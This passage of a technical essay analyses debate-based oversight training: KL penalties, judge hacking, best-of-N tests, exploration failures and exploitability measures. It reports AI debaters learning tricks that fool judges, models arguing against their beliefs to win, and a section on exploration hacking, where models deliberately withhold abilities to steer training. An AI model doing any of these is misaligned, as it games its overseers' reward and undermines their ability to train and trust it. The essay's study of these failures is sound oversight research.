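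A given β also keeps the prover closer to its starting policy when the debate is deeper. In a prover-estimator debate of depth $d$, an honest prover may earn only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ more than one that is always wrong. With that margin, ρ = 2 and β = 0.05, a prover that starts truthful 10% of the time would end at 28% in a debate of depth three and at 11% in one of depth six. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried to train this protocol with a KL penalty on the prover, and the prover barely moved from its starting policy. The penalty could explain this, but a weak reward signal could explain it equally well.

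### What a weak penalty lets through

The penalty has benefits, even though the table might suggest making β as small as possible. With β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective no longer refers to the starting model, and the model may lose skills it had before. A penalty also keeps the model near the replies on which the reward model was trained, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Similarly, the developer can test a frozen judge on replies from the starting model, but would learn little from those tests about replies that the starting model almost never gives.

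Suppose one reply in 10,000 from the starting model is a false answer with a trick that makes the judge accept it 90% of the time. Truthful answers again make up 10% of replies, and the rest are ordinary false answers.

| | At the start | β = 0.10 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 10% | 23% | 38% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary false answer | 89.99% | 76% | 46% | under 0.01% |
| False answer with the trick | 0.01% | 0.5% | 15% | 99.97% |

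The β that produced 94% truthful answers without the trick now produces almost none. Moving entirely to a reply with starting probability p incurs a penalty of β ln(1/p). For the trick, this penalty is 0.46 when β is 0.05 and 0.18 when β is 0.02. The trick's reward is 0.4 higher than that of an ordinary false answer, which exceeds the penalty at the smaller β but not at the larger. A weaker penalty makes rare replies easier to adopt, whether or not they are honest, and the judge's verdict determines which of them spread.

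No value of β gives much more than 38% truthful answers here. A better starting model helps far more than adjusting β. If half of its replies are truthful and the trick is as rare as before, β = 0.05 leads to 82% truthful answers and 7% that use the trick. The penalty works best when honest answers are common at the start and the judge's weaknesses are hard to find by chance.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. A model that learns a trick on the few prompts where it works could therefore start using it everywhere, which probably makes tricks more dangerous than the table suggests. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, models trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for models trained on the judge's verdicts. They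 conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors across questions.

### The starting point and the rules of the game

Starting weights and prompts set the players' first policies. The rules of the game are the order of turns, what the judge sees and how it awards reward. The rules determine which equilibria exist, and the starting point affects which of them training reaches. A developer might hope that the starting point matters less as training gets longer. Lessons about good rules would then carry over from small experiments to large training runs, even if lessons about good prompts did not.

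In the unbiased toy game without a penalty, every proposer that sometimes tells the truth ends up truthful, because the game has only one equilibrium. The starting point affects only how long this takes. With the critic fixed at S, a proposer trained by exact policy gradient needs about 3.5 times as much training to reach 95% truthful answers if it starts at 1% as it does if it starts at 10%.

In other games, the effect of the starting point never fades. The proposer with the four-step argument ended up bluffing if too few of its steps were genuine at the start, and more training only made it bluff more consistently. In the toy game with the biased judge, the starting mixture sets the size of the loop that the players follow indefinitely. A fixed KL penalty towards the starting model also makes that model's influence permanent, since the solution depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

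Experiments by Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that rules matter more than prompts. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up quibbling just like one told to argue against every solution. Proposers prompted to give wrong answers recovered and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Changing a rule had a much larger effect. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques.

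But a prompt changes the starting point only mildly, since the model can learn to ignore it. All of these runs began from the same weights, so they don't show whether training would also override a dishonest habit stored in the weights.

### Testing a starting model before training

A developer can rule out some starting models before any training. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only when it recognised correct answers better than the judge did alone, so the developer can compare a candidate critic with the judge on questions with known answers.

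A critic that passes this test may still be unable to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic using correct labels. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. The developer therefore also needs to check how the judge responds to the critic's correct objections.

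*Best-of-N selection* goes further and imitates some of the effects of training without changing any weights. The developer samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied this to both players. Their main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B. They chose 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs that the debater solved between 5% and 60% of the time. For each question, they did the following:

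1. They sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge read each exchange and gave the probability that the solution was correct.
3. To imitate a trained critic, they drew m critiques of a solution and kept the one that lowered the judge's score the most. The average result over many such draws became the solution's score.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, they drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score.
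5. They checked whether that solution was actually correct.

The researchers calculated the selection probabilities exactly instead of simulating the draws. With N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) and n draws, the solution of rank k is selected with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ. For N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The debaters' replies cost about $500 per question.

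Without a critic, selecting solutions raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the judge's approval rose but accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal further improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

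On average, selecting the most damaging critique barely changed accuracy. A follow-up comment on the post attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging, which makes each solution's score less noisy. The effect of selection varied between problems. In one programming problem, a weak critique tested the solution's wrong formula on small cases where it happened to give the right answer, so the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique found a case where the formula failed, and the judge's estimate fell to 0. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting among them lowered accuracy.

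These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who concluded from preliminary runs with frozen critics that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. But best-of-N selection puts much less pressure on the critic than training does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may become useful only once the proposer starts to exploit the prompted one. The experiment was also too small to detect modest benefits.

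Best-of-N selection can't reveal strategies that the starting model almost never produces, whether they are tricks or honest arguments. It can only keep a reply that appears among the n draws, so it multiplies the reply's probability by at most n. A trick used in one solution in 1,000 could rise to at most 2% with n = 20, and a pool of 50 solutions would contain it only about 5% of the time. Training can raise a trick's probability much more, as it did when the model trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge in most of its solutions. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show a trick spreading from one question to others. These limits make it better for rejecting a combination of starting model, judge and rules than for approving one.

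### Arguing for what the model believes

A starting model also has beliefs, in the sense that it gives consistent answers to many questions. If a model were more persuasive when arguing for its beliefs, debate might reward sincerity. To test this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times, took each model's most common answer as its belief, and dropped questions on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed. On the remaining 145 questions, each model argued both sides against the other models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge.

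All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. The researchers see this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs. When both sides spoke simultaneously, it favoured the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments and rated those *against* the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant, which is hard to explain if sincerity itself makes arguments better.

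Even before training, the models were also willing to argue against their beliefs when doing so could help them win. When the researchers described a judge with opposing views and let a model choose which side to argue, it often chose the judge's side. Without such a description, it rarely argued against its own beliefs.

Even a real advantage for sincerity would favour honesty only where the model's beliefs are correct. Suppose that arguing for a belief adds 0.15 to the judge's acceptance rate in the toy game with the critic fixed at S. Truth then earns 0.25 more than falsehood on topics where the proposer believes the truth, but 0.05 less on topics where it believes something false. If the proposer starts out truthful 90% of the time on the first set of topics and 10% on the second, training with β = 0.05 moves these shares to 99.9% and 4%. Average accuracy could rise while the model argued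 for its false beliefs more often, so the developer should measure accuracy separately for each topic before and after training.

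## Finding winning honest arguments the model rarely tries

An honest argument can win every time the model makes it and still play no part in training, because policy gradient reinforces only the replies the model samples. If each attempt produces a winning honest reply with probability p, then K attempts produce at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With p = 1/10,000 and 64 attempts per question, the model would find a winning honest reply to about 0.64% of such questions. Raising the number of attempts to 256 takes four times as much sampling and raises the figure to only 2.5%. The chance can be even lower in debates with several turns. If winning takes five good moves and the model makes each with probability 0.1, the whole sequence occurs once in 100,000 debates.

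Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each question and scores each reply by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every reply fails, as often happens, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of them. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem on 64,000 training questions. With eight attempts per question at each step, the model went through long stretches of training without solving many of them even once.

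In mathematics with an answer key, the developer can at least see that the reward is zero. In a debate, false answers sometimes win, so the rewards within a group differ and training continues. The more successful false answers become more common and the reward rises, but the developer can't tell from the reward curve that an honest argument would have earned more.

Learning is also slow at first, even once the honest reply appears. In the original toy game with the critic fixed at S, a proposer trained by exact policy gradient needs about 260 times as much training to reach 95% truthful answers when it starts at 0.01% as when it starts at 10%.

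A better algorithm can't remove this cost entirely. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied algorithms that can access a language model only by sampling from it. For a simplified type of model, they proved that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to

$$\min\{C,\; e^{R/\beta}\},$$

where C is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any reply's starting probability, R is the maximum reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the best policy takes a reply from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, C is about 10,000. (With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the other term is about 485 million.) Algorithms that deliberately seek out informative replies can get by with far fewer rewards, but not with fewer samples. That would still help a developer whose judges are people, since their verdicts probably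 cost more than the model's replies.

### When honesty is harder to find

An honest critique is often harder to find than a spurious one. To expose a false proof, an honest critic has to find the step that fails, whereas a spurious critique can be about any step.

The toy game's reward of 0.8 for a genuine critique of a false answer applies only if the critic finds the flaw. Suppose a critic that looks for the flaw but points to the wrong step earns only 0.3. Looking then earns more on average than a routine objection, which earns 0.5, only if the critic finds the flaw more than 40% of the time. A less skilled critic will learn to stop looking, even though a skilled one would earn more by looking.

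The honest side doesn't always have this disadvantage. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic only has to check the written-out steps. A dishonest proposer facing a good critic and a good judge also has to search, because most false answers contain obvious mistakes. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only has to give well-calibrated probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

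But in that protocol, the honest prover has to do its own search for subclaims that it can defend and that together tolerate small errors. Buhl and colleagues warn that this could take a lot of computation, because turning knowledge learned from many examples into a deductive argument might require a very large tree of subclaims.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train language models on this protocol, using multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY benchmark. The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters. Stronger language models stood in for the human judge and labelled the subclaims as true or false, with a majority vote over several checks at the end of each debate. Each iteration of training had up to three steps:

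1. The prover and the estimator debated each claim in a batch three times.
2. The estimator trained on the labels to reduce its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0).
3. On every fifth iteration, the prover trained by GRPO with a KL penalty.

The prover's policy barely changed from its starting point. Its average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

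Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training, and deny that scale or implementation explains it. But they also list small models, limited compute, shallow debates and a lack of supervision for the subclaims as likely contributors, and they describe the judge models' labels as noisy.

These limits could explain the result without any structural mismatch. A run of 100 iterations contains only 20 rounds of prover updates, and the 8B model had about 24 such rounds in four days of training. If a coherent and useful set of subclaims appears in one debate in 100, there is about a 3% chance that any of three debates about the same claim will contain such a set. With so few chances, a prover could stay near its starting policy even if the incentives were perfect.

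The game's incentives are an especially poor explanation for the estimator's failure to improve reliably, because it was trained by ordinary supervised learning, with labels for its subclaims and no strategic reward. Noisy labels, incoherent subclaims or a model too small for long passages would each explain the failure.

Guan and Hou also replaced the protocol's zero-sum reward. They trained the estimator to minimise its error against the labels, and rewarded the prover both for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Training for calibration is a sensible substitute because the estimator needs accurate probabilities against an honest prover, but the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover the new game. In the original protocol, a prover can avoid ever losing reward by declaring every probability about right. An average reward below zero therefore means that the prover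 never learned this simple strategy or that the modified game didn't offer it.

Shallow debates are a weaker explanation, because an honest prover's guaranteed reward is larger when the debate has fewer levels, which should have made learning easier. But because the debates were shallow, the experiment didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments, as the paper acknowledges.

The paper describes two other baselines, a model trained to answer directly and an ordinary debate, but its results compare the trained system only with an untrained one. It is therefore unclear whether this setup could have taught such small models anything. The experiment is good evidence that small models don't learn the protocol in a few dozen updates, but weak evidence about what larger models would do with more training.

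Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for a second attempt. The developer would first make the labels reliable, then select coherent subclaims, then train the estimator alone, and only then train the two players together. This would show which part fails. They also suggest a stricter KL penalty in the last stage, which seems misplaced because the prover hardly changed under the existing one.

### Helping the model find the argument

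The most direct remedy is to show the model good arguments. Supervised training on demonstrations doesn't require the model to find these arguments itself, but someone has to write them, and Qu and colleagues found that this training often limited how much the model gained from later reinforcement learning. They instead gave the model the beginning of a correct solution as a hint and had it complete the rest, while also training it on the same problems without hints. The trained model solved 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts, without hints at test time.

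According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), an attempt guided by a hint is a better use of compute than another unguided one exactly when it is more likely to succeed. In the example with 64 attempts, suppose the developer adds a hint to half of them, and a hint raises an attempt's chance of success from 0.01% to 5%. The chance of at least one success on a question then rises from 0.64% to about 81%.

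In a debate, the developer could plant an error in a correct solution and tell the critic roughly where it is. This works for questions with known answers, but the critic would have to apply what it learned to questions where nobody can give it a hint.

Adding easier questions sometimes works. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to one of its tips. With ten branches of ten points, the model never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. When they added an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points, it learned to solve the hard ones too. Adding puzzles with only two branches didn't help, because the model often learned to check two branches and then guess. Puzzles with branches of only two points didn't help either, because the model could look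 up the answer without searching.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. Mixing in easier problems sped up progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Updates concentrated on problems the model could already solve sometimes. Even a closely related easy problem only partly removed this effect. The most likely reason for the difference is that the five-branch puzzles required the same search as the harder ones. Easy examples for a critic should therefore put the error in unpredictable places, because a critic that always finds the error in the last line will learn to look only there.

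Rewards for intermediate steps could in principle reduce the number of attempts far more. If the developer could recognise a good move as soon as the model made it, the five-move debate would take about 50 attempts, ten per move, instead of 100,000. But recognising a good move is hard. Two of the methods Prakash and Buvanesh tested judge a step by whether it changes the success rate of later attempts, so they give no signal when no attempt succeeds. The researchers also tried scoring the steps with helper models that solved 65% or 85% of the hard puzzles, but the trained model still failed and often repeated characters or words. *InfoFlow* (2025) adds rewards for sub-goals when training search agents, but reports that exploration still limits progress on harder questions. In an oversight game, each extra reward also gives the players another judgement to exploit.

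Encouraging variety alone has helped less. When Qu and colleagues rewarded the model for less predictable word choices, its output became increasingly random and it solved no more of the hard problems. Rewarding it for succeeding at least once in several attempts didn't help either. A model can vary its wording without trying a different argument, and variety in arguments is hard to measure. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) says it is unclear which exploration methods from other areas of reinforcement learning, if any, will scale to modern language models.

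### Models that avoid an argument deliberately

A model engages in *exploration hacking* when it deliberately avoids trying rewarded behaviour so that training does not reinforce that behaviour. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for identifying it. First, the model almost never produces the desired behaviour on some of the training questions. Second, the model is capable of that behaviour, and would show it under a similar prompt or after a small change to its weights. A model that lacks the skill fails the second condition. But the conditions don't establish intent, because a model may leave a skill unused out of habit.

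The researchers fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters to withhold particular abilities, and some kept withholding them through further reinforcement learning. So the behaviour can survive training, at least in models deliberately trained to show it.

The researchers also tested whether existing models do this of their own accord. Exploration hacking was rare when they told the models only that they were in training. It became more common in some models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the prompt gave them more information and a reason to hold back. In another test, where models found information about their training in files, a judge model classified 18% to 23% of the responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. These rates are somewhat at odds with the paper's summary that current models don't do it spontaneously, but the tests measured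 single responses and involved no training. To change the outcome of a training run, a model would have to hold back consistently, and many models that reasoned about their training didn't act on that reasoning.

Buhl and colleagues had earlier named exploration hacking as the main reason training might stop short of a global equilibrium, but they called this "mostly a hunch". Accidental failures to explore are well documented, but researchers have observed deliberate failures mainly in models they had trained to fail this way or had given information and reasons to hold back. These results may already be out of date, since more capable models have appeared since the tests. Encouragingly, supervised training on examples of good performance quickly restored the withheld abilities.

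### Evidence that no high reward remains

An *exploration guarantee* is evidence that a model is not missing out on high reward from strategies it hasn't tried. It doesn't require the developer to determine whether the model is holding back deliberately. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, but they list six early ideas.

| Method | What it would measure | How it could mislead |
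|---|---|---|
| Train a model to predict the returns to exploration | The reward that untried strategies would add | Its training data come from strategies that models have tried, so it may underrate new ones |
| Take the best of n replies from a trusted model | A minimum for what further training should find | The trusted model may be too weak to find the best honest arguments |
| Build a formal explanation from the network's internals | Whether learning stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed | The explanation may omit the part of the network that matters |
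| Analyse small perturbations | Whether some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward | A better strategy may be far from the current one |
| Study models trained to hold back | Whether methods that force exploration work on them | A model that holds back on its own may respond differently |
| Train the critic further against a frozen proposer | Whether the proposer's reward falls | The critic may also fail to explore |

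The last method has a more serious gap. Suppose the proposer in the original toy game always lies and the critic always gives genuine critiques. The proposer earns 0.2, and training the critic further can't lower that, because genuine critique is already the best response to a lie. The proposer therefore passes the test, although it could earn 0.9 against the same critic by telling the truth. To rule this out, the developer would also have to freeze the critic and train a new proposer, or show that the first proposer's reward was already as high as an honest proposer could secure.

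Perturbation analysis can fail in a similar way. Someone who tested only small changes would conclude that the bluffing proposer with the four-step argument had nothing left to learn. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this research programme, Pfau proposes trying to find directions for changing the weights that would make such a test informative, but says that theoretical results of this kind are still a long way off.

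Pfau also describes a search for "bad contexts", inputs that are close to the training questions but would make the model behave differently. If a slightly different prompt leads a critic to raise a strong objection that it never raised in training, training has probably missed that objection. Finding such prompts efficiently would probably require access to the model's internals, and an unsuccessful search might just mean that the search was too weak.

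All of these methods depend on a good judge, because the missed reward they detect may come from a trick that the developer doesn't want the model to find. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much more useful when the developer trusts the reward.

For questions with known answers, developers can already check this more directly. They can give a capable model the correct answer, ask it for the best honest argument, and test that argument against the current critic before the same judge. If the argument gets a clearly higher reward than the trained proposer's own replies, training has missed a winning honest strategy. If it gets a lower reward, the argument may be poor, or the judge may not reward honesty on that question.

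## Measuring the distance from equilibrium and the dishonesty it allows

Training never stops exactly at an equilibrium, so a developer needs to know how far away the models are and how many false answers that distance leaves room for. The usual measure is *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. If $u(a,b)$ is the expected reward of proposer $a$ against critic $b$, and $v$ is the value of a zero-sum game, then

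$$\text{exploitability}(a) = v - \min_b u(a,b).$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In the original toy game, where v is 0.60, a proposer that lies on one question in five earns 0.58 against a critic that always objects. No critic can reduce its payoff further, so its exploitability is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02.

### How many lies fit into the slack

Suppose that on every question, the truth earns the proposer at least Δ more than a falsehood against the current critic. A proposer that lies on a share q of questions then earns at least qΔ less than it would by always telling the truth. If its reward is within α of the best it could get, qΔ can't exceed α, so

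$$q \le \frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

The same bound holds with exploitability in place of α if telling the truth has this advantage against an equilibrium critic. No proposer can earn more than v against such a critic, so one that lies a share q of the time earns at most v − qΔ.

In the toy game, Δ is 0.1, because the proposer earns 0.6 for a true answer and 0.5 for a false one against a critic that always objects. A slack of 0.02 therefore allows lies on up to 20% of questions. The proposer described above lies on 20% and could gain 0.02 by always telling the truth. The critic has nothing to gain by changing its strategy, since it earns 0.42 by objecting and would earn 0.24 with genuine critiques. The pair is therefore within 0.02 of equilibrium.

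The same slack allows fewer lies when the judge is better. If the judge accepted 80% of true answers against this critic instead of 60%, Δ would be 0.3 and a slack of 0.02 would allow lies on fewer than 7% of questions. If the judge's bias makes Δ negative, low exploitability is no longer evidence of honesty. In the biased toy game with a = 0.4, the equilibrium proposer lies on 62.5% of questions and has an exploitability of zero, while a proposer that always tells the truth has an exploitability of 0.0625.

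The bound also depends on the smallest margin, not the average one. Suppose Δ is 0.1 on 90% of questions and 0.01 on the other 10%. Lying on all of that 10% lowers the proposer's average reward by 0.001. With a slack of 0.02, the proposer can also lie on another 19% of questions, or 29% in total.

### What prover-estimator debate would require

In the theorem about approximate equilibria of prover-estimator debate, $1/\rho^{d+1}$ takes the place of Δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate ρ for the claim that a majority of studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds do. An estimator could pick a random quarter of the supporting studies and declare them all false. This would always overturn the majority, although each supporting study would have only a 25% chance of being declared false, so the argument has ρ = 4.

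With ρ = 4, a depth of d = 3 and ε = 0.02, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, or about 0.004. The theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 90% of questions if the slack is below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008. It also requires that provability and stability each fail on at most about one question in 12,800. Of the 10% of answers that may be wrong, failures of these two conditions account for 4 percentage points, the estimator's imperfect probabilities for 2, and the players' slack for 4.

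Checking such a small slack would take an enormous number of debates. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average shrinks to 0.00008 only after

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.02/256}\right)^2 \approx 41 \text{ million debates.}$$

Each of these debates ends with a judgement by a person or by a model that imitates one. A developer who wanted the threshold to be two standard errors wide would need four times as many debates. To be 95% confident that stability fails on no more than one question in 12,800, the developer would also need to check about 38,000 questions without finding a failure.

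These figures would be much less strict if the arguments were better supported or the debates were shallower. If nine-tenths of the studies support the drug, the same reasoning gives ρ = 2.25. The table keeps ε at 0.02 and the standard deviation at 0.5.

| Studies in support | ρ | Depth | Slack must be below | Each condition may fail on | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 4 | 3 | 0.00008 | 1 question in 12,800 | 41 million |
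| Nine-tenths | 2.25 | 3 | 0.0008 | 1 question in 1,280 | 410,000 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 1 | 0.00125 | 1 question in 800 | 160,000 |

Paired comparisons, in which the developer runs two provers on the same questions, would also help because much of the variation between questions cancels out. Cutting the standard deviation of the difference to 0.05 would reduce the number of debates needed by a factor of a hundred. A tighter proof might also allow more slack.

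These figures are sufficient for the guarantee, but training may succeed without meeting them. The proof allows for the worst possible estimator, and actual estimators may be much less damaging. Training also doesn't need this much precision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal appears after on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, which is 64 here. That estimate may be too low if rewards are noisy. If their standard deviation is 0.5, it takes about 16,000 debates to reduce the standard error to 1/256.

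### Freeze one player and train the other

The most direct test has two parts. The developer freezes the proposer and trains a new critic against it, then freezes the original critic and trains a new proposer. If both new players are exact best responses, their gains add up to

$$\max_{a'} u(a',b) - \min_{b'} u(a,b'),$$

which is the sum of the two original players' exploitabilities. The developer doesn't need to know v to calculate it. For the toy proposer that lies on one question in five, a new critic gains nothing and a new proposer gains 0.02.

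An exact best response is impractical to compute in a large game because this requires going through every way the game could continue. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning and used its reward to estimate exploitability. The estimate converged to the true value in small games. In large games, the opponent learned to exploit even an agent trained by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games.

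A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better one might gain more. This is a serious problem because the α/Δ bound requires an upper bound on the slack. If a new proposer gains 0.02 in the toy game but the best one would gain 0.06, the original could be lying on 60% of questions instead of 20%. KataGo looked very strong in self-play, yet an adversary trained to beat it won almost every game. The developer should therefore report how much training the new player received, and repeat the test with different starting models and learning methods.

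Results from other games show how much the details of the test matter:

- *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against frozen copies of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. A small network was enough for these opponents, because a frozen player doesn't adapt. Against a copy of Solly from early in training, they won an average of about 1.0 per round.
- *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used two kinds of exploiter against programs that play a seven-player strategy game, and reports a separate lower bound for each. The programs were least exploitable when they sampled their moves at a temperature of 0.5. A lower temperature made their moves stronger on average but also more predictable. A developer should therefore test a debater at the temperature it will use in deployment.
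- *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tested an imitation of its program, SearchBot, instead of SearchBot itself. The exploiter scored at least 42%, where an even share among seven players would be about 14%. But the original is almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper imitation for these tests faces a similar problem, because the new player may exploit errors that the people wouldn't make.

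Some methods train the players to directly reduce their estimated exploitability. *ApproxED* (2023) does this by training the players together with models that predict the best responses to them. A developer who used such a method for debate would need to make the final measurement of exploitability with a new opponent, because the players might have learned to defend only against the opponents used in training.

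In prover-estimator debate, the test with a frozen estimator can also be too strict. Under the theorem, the estimator can adapt to each prover, so a new prover may beat an estimator that was adequate against the old one. The developer should let the estimator train against the new prover before counting that prover's gain as slack. If the gain disappears, the old prover may still have been close to its best policy.

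### Compare players from different points in training

In *cross-play*, a proposer from one point in training debates critics from other points. Kenton and colleagues used this to track their debate run, pairing each player with opponents saved 5% of training earlier and later. They did so because self-play reward can stay flat while both players are still changing. The table below uses made-up numbers to show the proposer's reward in such a case.

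| | Earlier proposer | Current proposer | Later proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier critic** | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| **Current critic** | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| **Later critic** | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The proposer improves against a fixed critic along each row, and the critic improves against a fixed proposer down each column. A developer who watched only self-play would miss both improvements, because self-play gives 0.50 at all three points. Against the current critic, the later proposer earns 0.06 more than the current one, so the current proposer's slack is at least 0.06. With Δ = 0.1, a slack of 0.06 would allow lies on 60% of questions.

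Cross-play takes little extra compute because it uses models the developer has already trained. It can show that training hasn't converged, but it can't confirm convergence, because both players may have stopped improving due to a local equilibrium or a failure to explore. Players that cycle can also look stable if the saved copies all come from the same point in the cycle, so the developer should vary the spacing between saved copies.

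Buhl and colleagues suggest using diminishing returns from training, along with a check that the outputs look reasonable, as evidence of a local equilibrium, but not of a global one. A flat reward curve is weaker evidence of convergence than cross-play, and it is not evidence of honesty, because a proposer that has settled on bluffing also produces a flat curve.

### Test on questions with known answers

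The developer can't learn from either of these tests which answers are true. To check that, the developer needs questions with known answers that the players did not train on. Accuracy on these questions measures lies directly, without any assumption about equilibria. The exploitability tests are still useful, because a proposer that is accurate today may have an incentive to change its strategy.

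The developer can use the same questions to estimate Δ. It has a model write both a true and a false answer to each question, runs the debates, and compares how often the judge accepts each kind. Comparing the true and false answers that the proposer happens to give would be less reliable, because its false answers will mostly be to harder questions, where the judge may also behave differently.

Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which measures how closely its verdicts match the correct ones, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always right):

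$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{m(1-m)}}.$$

As before, J is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Let t be the share of answers that are correct and m the share that the judge accepts. Suppose the proposer in the toy game tells the truth on 80% of questions. The coefficient is 0.66 if the critic gives genuine critiques and 0.08 if it always objects. The proposer is equally truthful in both cases, so the developer needs to track the proposer's accuracy separately.

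Repeated answers to the same question contain less information than answers to different questions. Suppose the developer samples eight answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5. The 8,000 answers contain about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, so a margin of error that ignores the correlation would be less than half as wide as it should be. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats such answers as independent, which makes their confidence in the comparison between debate and the baseline too high.

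They also scored only the final answer, so a solution with flawed reasoning could count as correct. Stricter scoring would take more work, but developers who plan to rely on a model's explanations need it. Good results in mathematics also may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues raise this concern about human judgement, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions.

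### Errors in one place

A developer who knows only that a model's overall accuracy is 90% doesn't know how the errors are distributed. If they occurred at random, the chance that three particular answers were all wrong would be one in a thousand, but if the model is always wrong about one topic, any three answers on that topic will all be wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about the remaining errors, including that the model might coordinate them to cause as much harm as possible.

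Average reward is a poor way to find such errors. Suppose the proposer in the toy game lies only about the security of a company's servers, the subject of 0.5% of the questions. With Δ = 0.1, these lies lower its average reward by 0.0005. If the standard deviation is 0.5 per debate, the standard error takes a million debates to fall to 0.0005. On questions about server security alone, the loss is 0.1, and the standard error falls to that size after 25 debates.

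A developer should therefore run the exploitability and accuracy tests separately on each topic where errors would do the most harm, because a random test of 1,000 questions would include only about five on server security. But the developer can't list every topic in advance, and the model may distinguish questions by features nobody thought to check, such as whether the person asking seems able to verify the answer.

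### True answers that still mislead

So far, "honest" has meant "correct", but a correct answer can still mislead by omission. Suppose a model accurately reports that a drug lowers blood pressure but leaves out that it damages the liver. If the judge checks only whether the report is correct, the full and selective versions earn the same reward. The advantage of completeness is then zero, so even a slack of zero doesn't limit misleading omissions.

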